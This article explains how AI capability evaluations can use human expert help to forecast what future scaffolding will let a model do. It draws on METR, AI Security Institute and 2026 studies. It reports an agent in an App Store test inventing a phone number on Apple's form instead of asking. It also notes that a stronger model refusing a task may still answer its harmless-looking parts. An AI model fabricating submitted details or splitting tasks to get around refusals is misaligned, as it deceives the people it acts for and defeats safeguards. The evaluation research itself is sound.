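# Human expert assistance in AI capability tests as a stand-in for future automation

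## Why evaluators let human experts help a model during tests

A capability test measures how well an AI model performs a set of tasks. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too, partly to find out whether someone could use the model to do serious harm. Usually the model works alone, but in some tests a subject expert steers it, corrects its mistakes, chooses among its answers or breaks the task into smaller pieces. One of several reasons evaluators allow this is that a model that succeeds with an expert's help today may later succeed without it, once programmers have built better software around the model.

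In a harmless test described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Apple blocks simulated clicks in the dialogs that confirm a login, a person had to approve the release, and the software running the agent crashed once and needed a restart. The other time, the agent failed to find login details that the team had already supplied.

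A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To publish an app, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop, returning the result of each action before the next. Kapoor and colleagues used an existing scaffold, OpenClaw, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A different scaffold might have kept better track of the login details, so the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

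Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show the most it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists some of the usual techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to plan, access to a command line or the internet, several attempts with the evaluator picking the best, a scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calls such improvements post-training enhancements because they come after the main training. It also includes better data for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The International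 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that weak elicitation leaves abilities hidden and that elicitation that fits the test too closely also gives a misleading estimate.

How much future software matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat its tests as scaffolds improve and respond if the results get worse. Redwood Research recommends such repeated testing in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, but only as long as the software stays secure on those servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, modify it and combine it with software invented later, and nobody can recall it. Before releasing an open-weight model, the evaluator therefore has to judge what it might do with software that does not exist yet.

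An evaluator could find out what a model would be able to do with further enhancement by spending months building the best possible scaffold. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, looked for a method that takes less work. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without the evaluator having to do all of the enhancing first. Letting a person do by hand what the software can't yet do is one such shortcut.

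### Three roles for a helper

A human helper can stand in for future software by doing what a later scaffold might do. In the app task, this could mean reminding the agent where the login details are or pointing out that a build has failed. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments are a promising, cheap way to forecast how capabilities may develop, but it describes this as an area of interest and reports no forecast that came true.

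The helper can also represent a skilled user of the current model. Redwood Research describes a red team (people who deliberately try to misuse a system to see what is possible) that stands in for a user who wants a model to do dangerous work. The team's results put an upper limit on the danger only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents, and Redwood Research doubts that any team can represent all the researchers who might work on a published model. The AI Security Institute similarly uses elicitation to picture what people with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power could get from a model.

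Human experts may also repair a faulty test, for example with a restart after a crash. Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, work around it and continue from there, or count the run as a success. This applies only to failures METR calls spurious, meaning they are easy to fix and uninformative about the model's underlying ability. Kapoor and colleagues note that doing this by hand is feasible in a test with only a few tasks but not in one with hundreds.

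Suppose that an evaluator asks a model to build and publish ten small programs. Unaided it manages two, and with an expert's help it manages seven. (The numbers are invented.) The seven would mean quite different things:

| Role of the helper | What 7 out of 10 would mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Future software | By some later date, the same model will publish about 7 of the 10 with nobody helping | Wait for the software, then run the same weights unaided |
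| Skilled user | An expert working with this model can publish about 7 of the 10 today | Compare with similar experts who work without the model |
| Repair crew | The model can already publish about 7 of the 10, and faults in the test hid this | Repair the test and run it again unaided |

Evaluators need to know how well the experts do without the model. If the same experts publish nine of the ten programs on their own but only seven with the model, then working with it has made them worse, and the score of seven is no sign of danger. Evaluators check this with a human uplift study. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines this as a study of whether an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with what the person could do otherwise, for instance with an internet search.

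The two roles also differ in how much help the expert should give. An expert acting as a skilled user may contribute everything he knows, because the test measures what he and the model can do together, but an expert standing in for future software should contribute only what software could plausibly supply. If the expert comes up with the one idea the whole program depends on, the run may still be a good test of what a skilled user can do with the model, but we may learn little from it about automation.

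One person can fill several roles within a single run. When the agent in the App Store test lost track of the login details, a team member suggested that it reuse the ones it had. The agent then searched its own memory, found a stored key in a hidden folder and carried on without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the problem to poor memory management, since the agent recovered once prompted. A scaffold with better memory might have given the same prompt, so this intervention fits the role of future software. The restart was a repair, though Kapoor and colleagues admit that blaming the infrastructure for the crash was a judgement call. A count of five interventions combines these different kinds of help. Kapoor and colleagues warn that without careful records of who did what, the headline result can make the agent seem more autonomous than it was. The International Network's general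 advice is to define precisely, in advance, what a test is to measure. For an assisted run, this means that the evaluator chooses the helper's role before the run starts.

### The stand-in claim

Only the first role in the table yields a forecast. To state it exactly, take a fixed set of tasks, a fixed budget and a model with fixed weights, and define three rates:

- U is the share of the tasks that the model solves unaided, with today's scaffold.
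- H is the share that it solves with expert help.
- F(T) is the best share that the same weights reach unaided, with software available by date T.

The stand-in claim is that H ≈ F(T). The assisted test overestimates what automation would achieve if H is higher than F(T), and underestimates it if H is lower. In the invented example, where U is 20% and H is 70%, the claim is that F(T) will be around 70%.

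The evaluator can measure U and H on the day of the test, but F(T) remains a forecast until T arrives. A large gap between U and H shows that the expert supplied something the unaided runs lacked, but it does not show that software will ever supply it. When METR wrote its guidelines, it acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method, and it called its recommendations informed and reasoned guesses.

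Even when the two rates match, predictions for individual tasks can also be wrong. Suppose that by date T a new scaffold lets the old model publish seven of the ten programs unaided, so that H and F(T) are equal, but the model had published only five of those seven with the expert's help. The expert-assisted test then produced two false alarms, which were programs the model published with help but not with the later automation. It also produced two misses, which were programs the model failed to publish even with help but did publish with the new scaffold. If the worry is about one particular dangerous task, a correct average is of little use, so the evaluator needs to keep results for each task.

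U can also be too low because the evaluator chose a poor scaffold. METR (2024) tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that two public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent with the same model. An evaluator who had measured U with either one would have found plenty of room for improvement, and might have credited future software with gains that were already available from existing software. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to start from the best scaffold they have, which keeps this error small.

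### What the evaluator has to fix first

The stand-in claim can't be refuted unless it specifies a date, T, because its defenders can always reply that the right scaffold is still to come. The date also affects whether the estimate is accurate. F(T) cannot fall as T moves later, because software that exists by one date still exists afterwards, so an H of 70% could be too high an estimate for next year and too low for five years from now. METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, proposes adjusting a measured score for what the model might do after "n months of elicitation effort". For an open-weight model, a calendar date seems better, because the effort comes from everyone who has downloaded the weights, and together they do much more work in six months than one team does.

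The evaluator should set a fixed budget because the effect of extra spending can be mistaken for ability. METR's most elaborate scaffold proposed eight actions at every step and had a second model pick the best, which used about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for the same number of steps. To keep the comparison fair, METR gave every agent 500,000 tokens per task, an amount at which success rates had stopped rising. The App Store run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, and partway through the agent found a way to cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A tight spending limit could have ended the run for reasons unrelated to app-building. The evaluator should also decide how many attempts the model gets and whether the limit is in dollars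 or tokens, since a dollar may buy more tokens by date T. One success in one attempt, as in the App Store test, shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

The requirement to keep the same weights is probably the easiest one to break. In METR's GPT-4 experiment on 195 tasks, better scaffolds around one version of GPT-4 raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training had raised it much more, from 5% for the raw model to 30%, with METR's simple scaffold used for both. The 5% may be unfairly low, because METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, and these models are now old. Still, an evaluator who counts fine-tuned versions as the same model may be forecasting a much larger effect than that of new scaffolds.

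Strictly, the claim that expert help stands in for future automation does not cover fine-tuning. A decision to publish weights must account for fine-tuning, as METR points out in its protocol, so the evaluator needs a separate estimate of its effect. The line between scaffolding and fine-tuning can also be unclear. METR's elaborate scaffold used two models. The first, whose weights were unchanged, proposed actions, and the second, a copy of the first fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions, chose the final one. An evaluator could reasonably count this as scaffolding or as fine-tuning, but has to choose before seeing the results.

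For the same reason, a newer model's success does not confirm the claim. Suppose a new model publishes all ten programs without help two years after the test. The experts' help did not necessarily predict this, because the new model has different weights and its success may come entirely from better training rather than better software. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its experiment because it was probably built on a different base model, so METR could not have attributed any gain to post-training work alone. Changing the model can make a large difference by itself. When METR kept its most elaborate scaffold and replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, the improvement was about as large as the one from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4.

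The new model's success shows that some combination of model and software can do the tasks unaided, but testing the stand-in claim requires running the old weights in the new scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same budget. METR's guidelines recommend a check of this kind, in which evaluators measure how agents actually perform later and compare that with the projection. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can run the test, but a closed model's old weights may no longer be available to anyone outside the company.

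## Which kinds of help future software could take over

Whether a later scaffold could replace an expert depends on what the expert did. Expert help ranges from ticking a CAPTCHA checkbox, which takes no knowledge of the task, to writing the hardest part of a program, which may take nearly all the knowledge the task requires. The table orders nine kinds of help from least to most substantive.

| Help | Software that could replace it | What that software would need to know |
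|---|---|---|
| Clearing an external obstacle | A tool with permission to log in, pay or approve | Passwords and permissions |
| Fixing a bug | Crash detection and an automatic restart | How the test should run |
| Reminding | A memory that brings back instructions and earlier results | What the model has already seen |
| Checking work | Automatic tests, or a second copy of the model as critic | What a correct result looks like |
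| Choosing among attempts | A program that ranks several answers | Which answer is better, without the answer key |
| Dividing up the task | A planner that hands out one piece at a time | What the pieces are, and which ones the model can manage |
| Hinting at strategy | A library of methods, or a stronger model as adviser | Which method suits this task |
| Supplying domain knowledge | A search tool, a specialist database or an adviser | Which fact is missing and where to find it |
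| Doing a step | Another program or model that can do the step | How to do the step itself |

The table's order is only rough. If a question has five possible answers and the expert says "wrong" after each of four different attempts, the checking has given the answer away. An expert who splits a proof into the right three parts has done much of the proving. Some obstacles at the top of the table, such as Apple's block on simulated clicks, are rules rather than technical problems, and better software may never remove them.

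Software can give a reminder using only what is already in the run. The kinds of help further down the table require more and more knowledge of the subject, and it becomes doubtful that software could replace the expert.

### METR's three classes of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines classify the model's failures rather than the helper's actions. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, runs the model on practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks, and sorts the remaining failures into three classes.

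A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a model that refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. The evaluator should fix all such failures, including those that first appear during the test.

A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in the run. The evaluator makes an honest effort to remove such failures on the practice tasks, but doesn't correct any that still occur during the test.

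Some failures are tradeoffs, where the fix is easy for one task but may do harm on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make its work worse on other tasks. METR lets the evaluator either correct tradeoffs during the test, as if they were spurious failures, or try to fix at least the five most important types in practice and then leave the rest uncorrected.

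Practice ends once the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and has also dealt with either all the major types of other failure or the top five causes, with new types now appearing in their place. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts to check that each failed run has an explanation and that the evaluator was justified in leaving it as a failure.

Bugs always count as spurious failures. METR lists several signs that a failure comes from a bad habit, such as giving up early or waiting for permission that nobody will give, and is therefore also spurious. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions but has no expertise in the subject can spot and correct the mistake, and GPT-4 can learn to identify examples reliably. The mistake also recurs, mostly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are has a bad habit, but one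 that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement, which is a real failure. A gap in knowledge is spurious only if a few generally useful facts would fill it, such as today's date or how the tools work, because the evaluator could put those into every prompt.

METR had not confirmed by experiment that these classes are natural groups or behave as it expects. METR's *Resources* adds that the score will be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. The score may be too low if they misclassify fixable failures, or if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific, correctable mistake.

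In the one small trial so far, METR classified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and counted 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion unsupported by its earlier reasoning. A person rewound each run to that point, had the model propose new actions, and continued with the first one without the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent got stuck repeating itself.

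Every action here came from the model. The person only checked and chose actions, and software could have done at least the checking. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognised the mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it. This gives the stand-in claim some support, but the evidence is thin. METR picked the runs because they contained this mistake, and some might have succeeded on a plain second attempt. Since all 20 cases contained the mistake, they also don't show how often GPT-4 Turbo would have rejected a sound action.

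Expert help in the ordinary sense goes much further than this. METR counts missing domain knowledge as a real failure, along with missing facts or hints that matter only for a particular task. Its guidelines therefore do not correct for the gaps a domain expert is best placed to fill. If an evaluator lets a biologist or a security specialist fill them, H will include successes that METR's method would count as failures, and treating H as a forecast assumes that software will one day supply the expertise as well.

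That assumption has some basis. METR says some real failures may happen because the scaffold is too simple and better tools would take a lot of work to find or build. For an open-weight model, somebody may well do that work before date T.

### Could software have worked out the same help?

Evaluators can use METR's classes to decide what to correct today, but they also need a way to judge which expert help a future scaffold could provide. One possible criterion is whether somebody could derive the help from the task, public material and the model's own output. A scaffold can have access to all three, but not to an answer key, an unpublished result or a trick the expert learned in practice and nobody wrote down.

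Suppose that one of the ten small programs in the earlier example must forecast how many loaves a bakery will sell each day, using three years of records from the till. In this invented transcript, an expert steps in five times:

1. A website with weather data asks visitors to prove that they are human, and the expert ticks the box.
2. The model starts to forecast weekly sales, and the expert points out that the instructions say daily.
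3. The forecasts match past sales almost perfectly. The expert tells the model to check whether the program can already see the figures it is supposed to predict.
4. The forecasts are wrong every August, and the expert suggests adding the dates of the school holidays.
5. The forecasts are also wrong for one particular March. The expert, who knows the owner, explains that a large hotel order went through the shop's till that month.

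The first intervention supplied no information, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. It is a repair, unless the evaluator is trying to measure whether the model can get past such boxes. The second clearly passes, because the correction was in the instructions. The third also passes, because a fixed checklist could have caught the mistake. Statistics textbooks warn against it, and the suspicious result was in the model's own output.

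The fifth fails because neither the records nor any public source mentions the hotel. The model could have identified March as odd and left it out, so the expert's help would have passed if he had suggested only that.

The fourth is the difficult one. School holiday dates are public and the August errors are visible, but hundreds of other public facts might explain a bad August, and the expert knew which one to try. A scaffold that found the holidays after testing 20 candidates could replace him within a reasonable budget, but one that had to test 10,000 probably couldn't.

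Almost any hint looks derivable once it is known. To guard against this, the evaluator can give the same three sources to a model or a non-expert, neither of whom has seen the expert's hint, and count how many guesses it takes to produce it. METR's check with GPT-4 Turbo was a test of this sort for one kind of mistake.

If the bakery program reached its target only after the fifth intervention, the run says little about future software.

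Some experimental evidence supports the criterion. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained small adviser models to write advice for a worker model whose weights stayed fixed. In three of the four experiments, the worker was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The training targets drew on the worker's past failures and the correct answers, but after training the advisers saw only the task.

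In one of these experiments, set in a simulated online shop, the share of purchases that were exactly right rose from 3.8% to 23.2% with advice. The worker had mostly lost points by not selecting options such as size and colour. A general instruction to click every required option did not help, but naming the exact button did. The shopping request already stated the size and colour, so a simple text-matching rule could extract them every time. Under METR's classification, this would probably count as a real failure or a tradeoff, because no single sentence added to every prompt would fix it, although the missing help was easy to derive.

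The advice worked less well for database queries, where accuracy rose only from 40.0% to 43.1%. The worker mainly needed information on which tables and columns to use, but the question didn't state this and the adviser had no access to the database's structure. When Koyluoglu picked the best of nine written strategies for each question in hindsight and ran the questions again, accuracy rose by 11.3 points. The trained adviser achieved about a quarter of that gain. An adviser with access to the database might have done better, so the evaluator needs to specify what the imagined software can access. He should also ask where its training would come from, because the shopping adviser learned from more than 6,000 examples with known answers and many tasks have nothing comparable.

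#### Who does the deriving

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same kinds of help from different sources. The agents had to fix bugs and add features in real software projects. The most useful help was a reproduction test, a small program that fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. When the test came from the benchmark's answer key, success on bug fixes rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. With five kinds of help from the key, all four pairings of model and benchmark reached at least 97%. An evaluator whose experts work from a known solution could therefore get a very high H from almost any competent model.

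Li and colleagues then had a stronger model produce the help without the key. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 26 percentage points when GPT-5 wrote the reproduction tests and by 4 to 14 points with the other kinds of help. The tests didn't need to be perfect to help, since only about a fifth of the tests that agents wrote reproduced the problem fully.

However, the weaker model gained at most 4 points when it prepared the help for itself in a separate stage. The reproduction tests were derivable, since GPT-5 produced them from the problem description and the code, but the weaker model gained little from trying to do the same in this scaffold. It might have gained more in a different one. Even so, the criterion has to specify which model derives the help. Evaluators should record help that the same model could produce in another role, such as critic or planner, separately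 from help that would require a stronger model.

### Writing an expert's procedure into the scaffold

Some expertise is a way of working rather than a set of facts, and programmers can write that way of working into a scaffold. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* Their agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a small model that answers questions about images. Each session had ten rounds, in which the agent chose the data, received the newly trained model's scores on eight benchmarks, and revised its choice. The training recipe stayed the same, so only the data could change the score.

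Kang and colleagues compared a plain prompt with two light scaffolds, whose advice was optional, and two heavy ones, whose procedure was compulsory.

| Guidance | What the agent had to do | Average score | Best score | Rounds that tried a new type of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Run the standard loop | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Light, strategies | Consider a list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
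| Light, papers | Consult summaries of published methods if useful | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Heavy, self-research | Give evidence, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Heavy, adapt papers | Choose a published method each round, justify it, adapt it and check the result | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

For comparison, random choices of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best published method designed for this task scored 33.3 with the same number.

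When advice was optional, the agent talked about more sophisticated methods but mostly kept adjusting how many examples it took from each source. When it had to follow a procedure for adapting papers, it tried those methods. After several failures, the agent combined two techniques in its best session that the procedure hadn't told it to use: a published method that selects examples the model finds hard, and a filter that removes the very hardest, which are often noise.

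A paragraph in the scaffold could plausibly replace an expert who says "stop adjusting the proportions and try a published method" in an assisted run. An expert who names the method also makes a choice that Kang and colleagues left to the agent.

The average score rose only from 33.7 to 34.0, though, which is less than the variation between sessions, and the higher figure of 34.9 is the best result of a single session. The other compulsory procedure grounded the agent's reasoning better but lowered its scores. Kang and colleagues note that their heavy scaffolds combine several ingredients, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The study shows that written procedure can change what an agent tries, but it doesn't show how much of an expert's help that replaces, because it had no condition in which a human expert helped the agent.

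### Later models as advisers

A scaffold could also get expertise from a newer model. The old open-weight model would still write the code, use the tools and submit the answer. At certain points, the scaffold would send the task and a record of progress to the newer model, then put its advice into the old model's next prompt. The old weights would stay the same, and programmers could replace the adviser whenever a better one appeared. Nobody would have to write the expertise down first, so software could supply even hints and domain knowledge.

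*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement with two of Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash as the worker and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the adviser. A small separate program, trained on practice tasks, decided when to consult the adviser, up to four times per task. It used only simple signals, such as how far the run had got and whether an error had appeared.

| Benchmark | Worker alone | Worker with adviser | Adviser alone |
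|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% |
| Customer service | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

The advice closed between 44% and 81% of the gap between the two models. In software engineering, its timing mattered a lot. Nearly the same amount of advice, given at random moments, brought the worker only to 28.0%. When the existing software around the worker decided when to ask, it asked less than once every two tasks, and the worker reached 29.3%. A human expert who watches a run also decides when to speak, so software that replaces the expert would have to choose when to give advice and also give good advice.

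The worker also has to follow the advice it gets. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining software-engineering failures. An expert in an assisted run who repeats advice until the model follows it, or who makes the change directly, gives more help than these advisers did.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* reports similar results for Anthropic's models, with large differences between tasks. On a test of finding information online, the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus as adviser. On a coding benchmark, the mid-sized Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points from the same adviser. Anthropic's developer guide, *Advisor tool*, says the arrangement is less suited to work in which every turn needs the adviser's full ability. A test in which a human expert had to step in at every turn is therefore poor evidence that a model consulted only occasionally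 could take over the expert's role.

None of these experiments gave a released open-weight model a much stronger adviser from a later generation. The pairing of GPT-4o with GPT-5 comes closest, since GPT-5 is newer, but both models are closed. The worker model in Koyluoglu's experiment had open weights, but its adviser was a small model trained for the task.

As defined, F(T) includes scaffolds with advisers, because an adviser is software and no person intervenes. But the old weights may then account for little of the performance, and anyone who can use the stronger model for the whole task doesn't need the old one. The old weights matter more if the stronger model costs too much to run at every step, or if it refuses the task as a whole but answers questions about harmless-looking parts of it. An evaluator could therefore make two forecasts, one for scaffolds that contain no model stronger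 than the one under test and one for scaffolds that may consult any model available by date T. Reminders and simple checks are relevant to the first forecast, while most specialist knowledge is relevant only to the second, unless the old model could find it in public sources by itself.

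## Running an assisted test and measuring the help given

After deciding which kinds of help to allow, an evaluator has to run the test in a way that measures how much the helper contributed. The model first attempts every task alone, then attempts them all again with an expert, who helps in fixed stages while someone keeps a record. The evaluator also does control runs to check whether something other than the expert's knowledge could explain the improvement.

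The expert should help with every task, including those the model has already solved. If the expert helps only with the failures, the model will solve some of them on the second attempt by luck, and the evaluator will wrongly credit the help. The evaluator will also miss any tasks where help makes the model do worse.

### Unaided runs first

The order of the assisted and unaided runs matters because people learn from the assisted ones. A team that has watched an expert correct the model fifty times knows where the model goes wrong, and may fix those problems in the prompt or the tools. A later unaided score would then include some of the expert's help.

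Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following instructions and using its tools. If it is, the set-up is probably at fault, and the evaluator should fix it before calling in an expert.

Dry runs help find other faults. Kapoor and colleagues did two before the App Store test and corrected several problems. They stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Preparing the computer, accounts and logging took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees.

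The instructions should also tell the model what help it may ask for. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that this was an evaluation, that they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input, and that it could freely hand tasks like CAPTCHAs to a human. They thought that without these instructions the agent might avoid asking even when it should, which would lead them to underestimate it. But when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. The team found this only later, in the logs, and thinks the instructions may have encouraged the agent to limit its requests. A low number of requests can therefore mean either that the model needed little help or that it guessed when it should have asked.

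### A ladder of help

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a way to find the least help with which an agent passes a test. They define five roles for the person involved:

- An observer can only watch and press an emergency stop.
- An approver confirms important actions and supplies things like passwords.
- A consultant gives the agent feedback and general direction.
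- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
- An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for support.

The evaluator first runs the tasks with a person acting as an observer. If the agent misses the pass mark, he runs them again with an approver and continues down the list until the agent passes, logging what the person does. Reaching an operator takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the agent will probably pass, then trying more or less help. Their procedure is a sketch, and they report no trial of it. They designed it to establish how autonomously an agent works, not to make forecasts.

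Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money if someone approves its actions is about as risky as one that can earn money alone. An evaluator should therefore treat a dangerous task that the model completed with only an approver's help much like one it completed unaided.

To test the stand-in claim, the evaluator needs a ladder that rises with the knowledge the expert contributes. The five roles mainly describe who is in charge. A consultant can give away the whole solution in one sentence, while an operator may direct every step of a routine job without adding an idea. The nine kinds of help in the previous section's table would make better rungs, perhaps in four groups:

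1. Clear outside obstacles and restart crashed software.
2. Remind the model of its instructions and point out errors.
3. Choose among its attempts and divide up the task.
4. Suggest methods, supply facts and do steps.

In the invented test with ten small programs, the model might publish two alone, then a total of three with help from the first rung, five with the second, six with the third and seven with the fourth. Reporting only the final seven would omit that three of the five extra programs needed only repairs, reminders and checks, which software could plausibly provide without a stronger model.

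Raising the level of help until the model passes creates a statistical problem, because each new level also gives the model another attempt. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of publishing a certain program on each attempt, and help makes no difference. Over five levels, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of succeeding at least once, and the evaluator will then conclude that it needed the help it was getting at the time. Such luck mostly averages out over a large set of tasks, but assisted tests are usually small. The evaluator should run each task several times at every level, starting fresh each time, and compare success rates.

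More help can also make the result worse. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at different levels of human participation, in areas including customer service, coding and research. In the best case, working as equal partners recovered 65.4% of the tasks that the model had failed alone. Giving the human a larger role sometimes helped little more and sometimes made results worse. In one example, a passenger wanted the cheapest economy flights for the following day. The agent working alone left him in business class. As an equal partner, it asked which cabin he wanted and booked correctly. With the human leading, it also booked correctly, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

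An evaluator who stops at the first success may never test the higher rungs, and one who tests only the top rung may get an H that is too low. Starting in the middle has the same weakness, since it assumes that success at one rung implies success at all the higher ones. Testing every rung is safer but costs several times as much.

### Who may step in, and when

Either the expert or the model can decide when the expert helps. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of 436 tasks in professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, compares the two approaches. In the first, an expert watched and took over the computer when the model made a serious error, strayed far from the task or was about to do something irreversible. In the second, the model could request help with a particular step, which the expert then did. The comparison covered two models and only one program, the code editor VSCode.

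| Model and tasks | Alone | Expert takes over | Model asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Neither model requested help on the basic tasks, and they averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 requests per task on the harder ones. The percentages fit a test with 18 basic tasks and 15 harder ones. If those counts are right, each model completed just one more task when it could ask for help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

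If an evaluator helps only on request, H may come out close to U because the model fails to detect that it is stuck. A later scaffold could detect this instead, like the small program that timed the advice in Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment. Letting the expert decide when to help therefore imitates future software better, but an impatient expert can take over too early. With GPT-5 on the basic tasks, the expert stepped in once per task on average, although the model could do more than half of the tasks alone.

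Written triggers reduce this problem. The expert might have to wait until the model has repeated a failing action three times, has spent a quarter of its budget without progress, or has submitted a program that doesn't run. Software could detect all of these. A trigger like "strayed far from the task" would be harder to detect automatically and leaves the decision to the expert's judgement. Using more than one expert per task also seems wise, since Wu and colleagues found that the benefit depended partly on who was helping.

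#### Helpers who have not seen the solution

The coding agents in the previous section solved nearly every task when their hints came from the answer key. An expert who has read the solution can pass on parts of it without meaning to, for example by objecting only to approaches they know will fail. The expert should therefore see only the task description given to the model.

Hints drawn from earlier experience of the same task have a similar effect. *Memphis* is a simulated task in which an agent has to buy parts and have them made into lamps. Its designers based it on an AI model's attempt to do this in the real world, and wrote a hint containing much of what that model had learned: where to buy parts, who could wire them, and that phone stands made good lamp stands but were scarce. *Memphis* (2026) reports that one agent, given the same simulated situations with and without the hint, averaged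 9.2 lamps per trial with it and 1.0 without. The agent did better with the hint in every situation in all three versions of the simulator. Without it, the agent rejected usable folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

An expert who has just read transcripts of the model's failures on a task has hindsight of this kind. Whether that is acceptable depends on the software the expert stands in for. A future scaffold could keep a record of failed attempts and learn from them, so an evaluator might reasonably let one expert read the transcripts. If the imagined scaffold would start each task without such a record, the expert should not read them.

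### The log

Kapoor and colleagues would let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, if evaluators record "precisely when, why, and how humans step in". The reasons matter for their own result because only one of the five interventions was due to the agent. They also published the full logs so that others could dispute their classification. In their survey of similar tests, almost every published one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or an account of costs alongside results.

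For a test of the stand-in claim, each entry in the log should contain:

- the time, and the trigger that allowed the expert to step in;
- his exact words or actions, and how long he spent;
- the rung of the ladder;
- where the knowledge came from (the instructions, a public source or his own experience);
- what the model did next.

The exact words matter because one sentence can determine whether a run succeeds. In one experiment in *DetourBench* (2026), four models worked on 40 problems in which they could always choose to open a certain view of the data. The only thing that varied was whether the starting text included a sentence naming this view. Without the sentence, the models used the view far less often and their success rate fell by 41 percentage points. A log entry such as "expert clarified the available tools" would make such a sentence look trivial.

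Where advice appears in the conversation also affects whether the model follows it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that four models together adopted 24.2% of hints placed in a message from the user and 14.5% of hints placed in the model's own side of the conversation. If an expert types advice as the user but the future scaffold would insert it somewhere else, the model may follow the expert more readily than it would follow the software.

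Results need the same detail, task by task. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), an agent attempted 165 web tasks with and without a written guide. It solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it, so 34 results changed for a net gain of six. On the 20 tasks gained, the guide cut the average number of actions from 15.0 to 8.9. Some of the losses occurred because the agent followed bad directions in the guide, such as an incomplete hint about a nearby place. Some results would probably also change if the agent tried again without the guide, so the evaluator needs repeated unaided runs to estimate how many changes to expect from chance.

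### Controls

Each control replaces one part of the assisted run, so that the evaluator can see whether that part explains the gain.

| Control | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | Similar experts do the tasks without the model | The expert did the work himself |
| Generic advice | The model gets general reminders at the same moments | Any interruption would have helped |
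| Wrong advice | The model gets a plausible but false hint | The model gained from having a hint, whatever it said |
| Equal compute | The unaided model gets the same tokens and attempts | The model gained from running longer |

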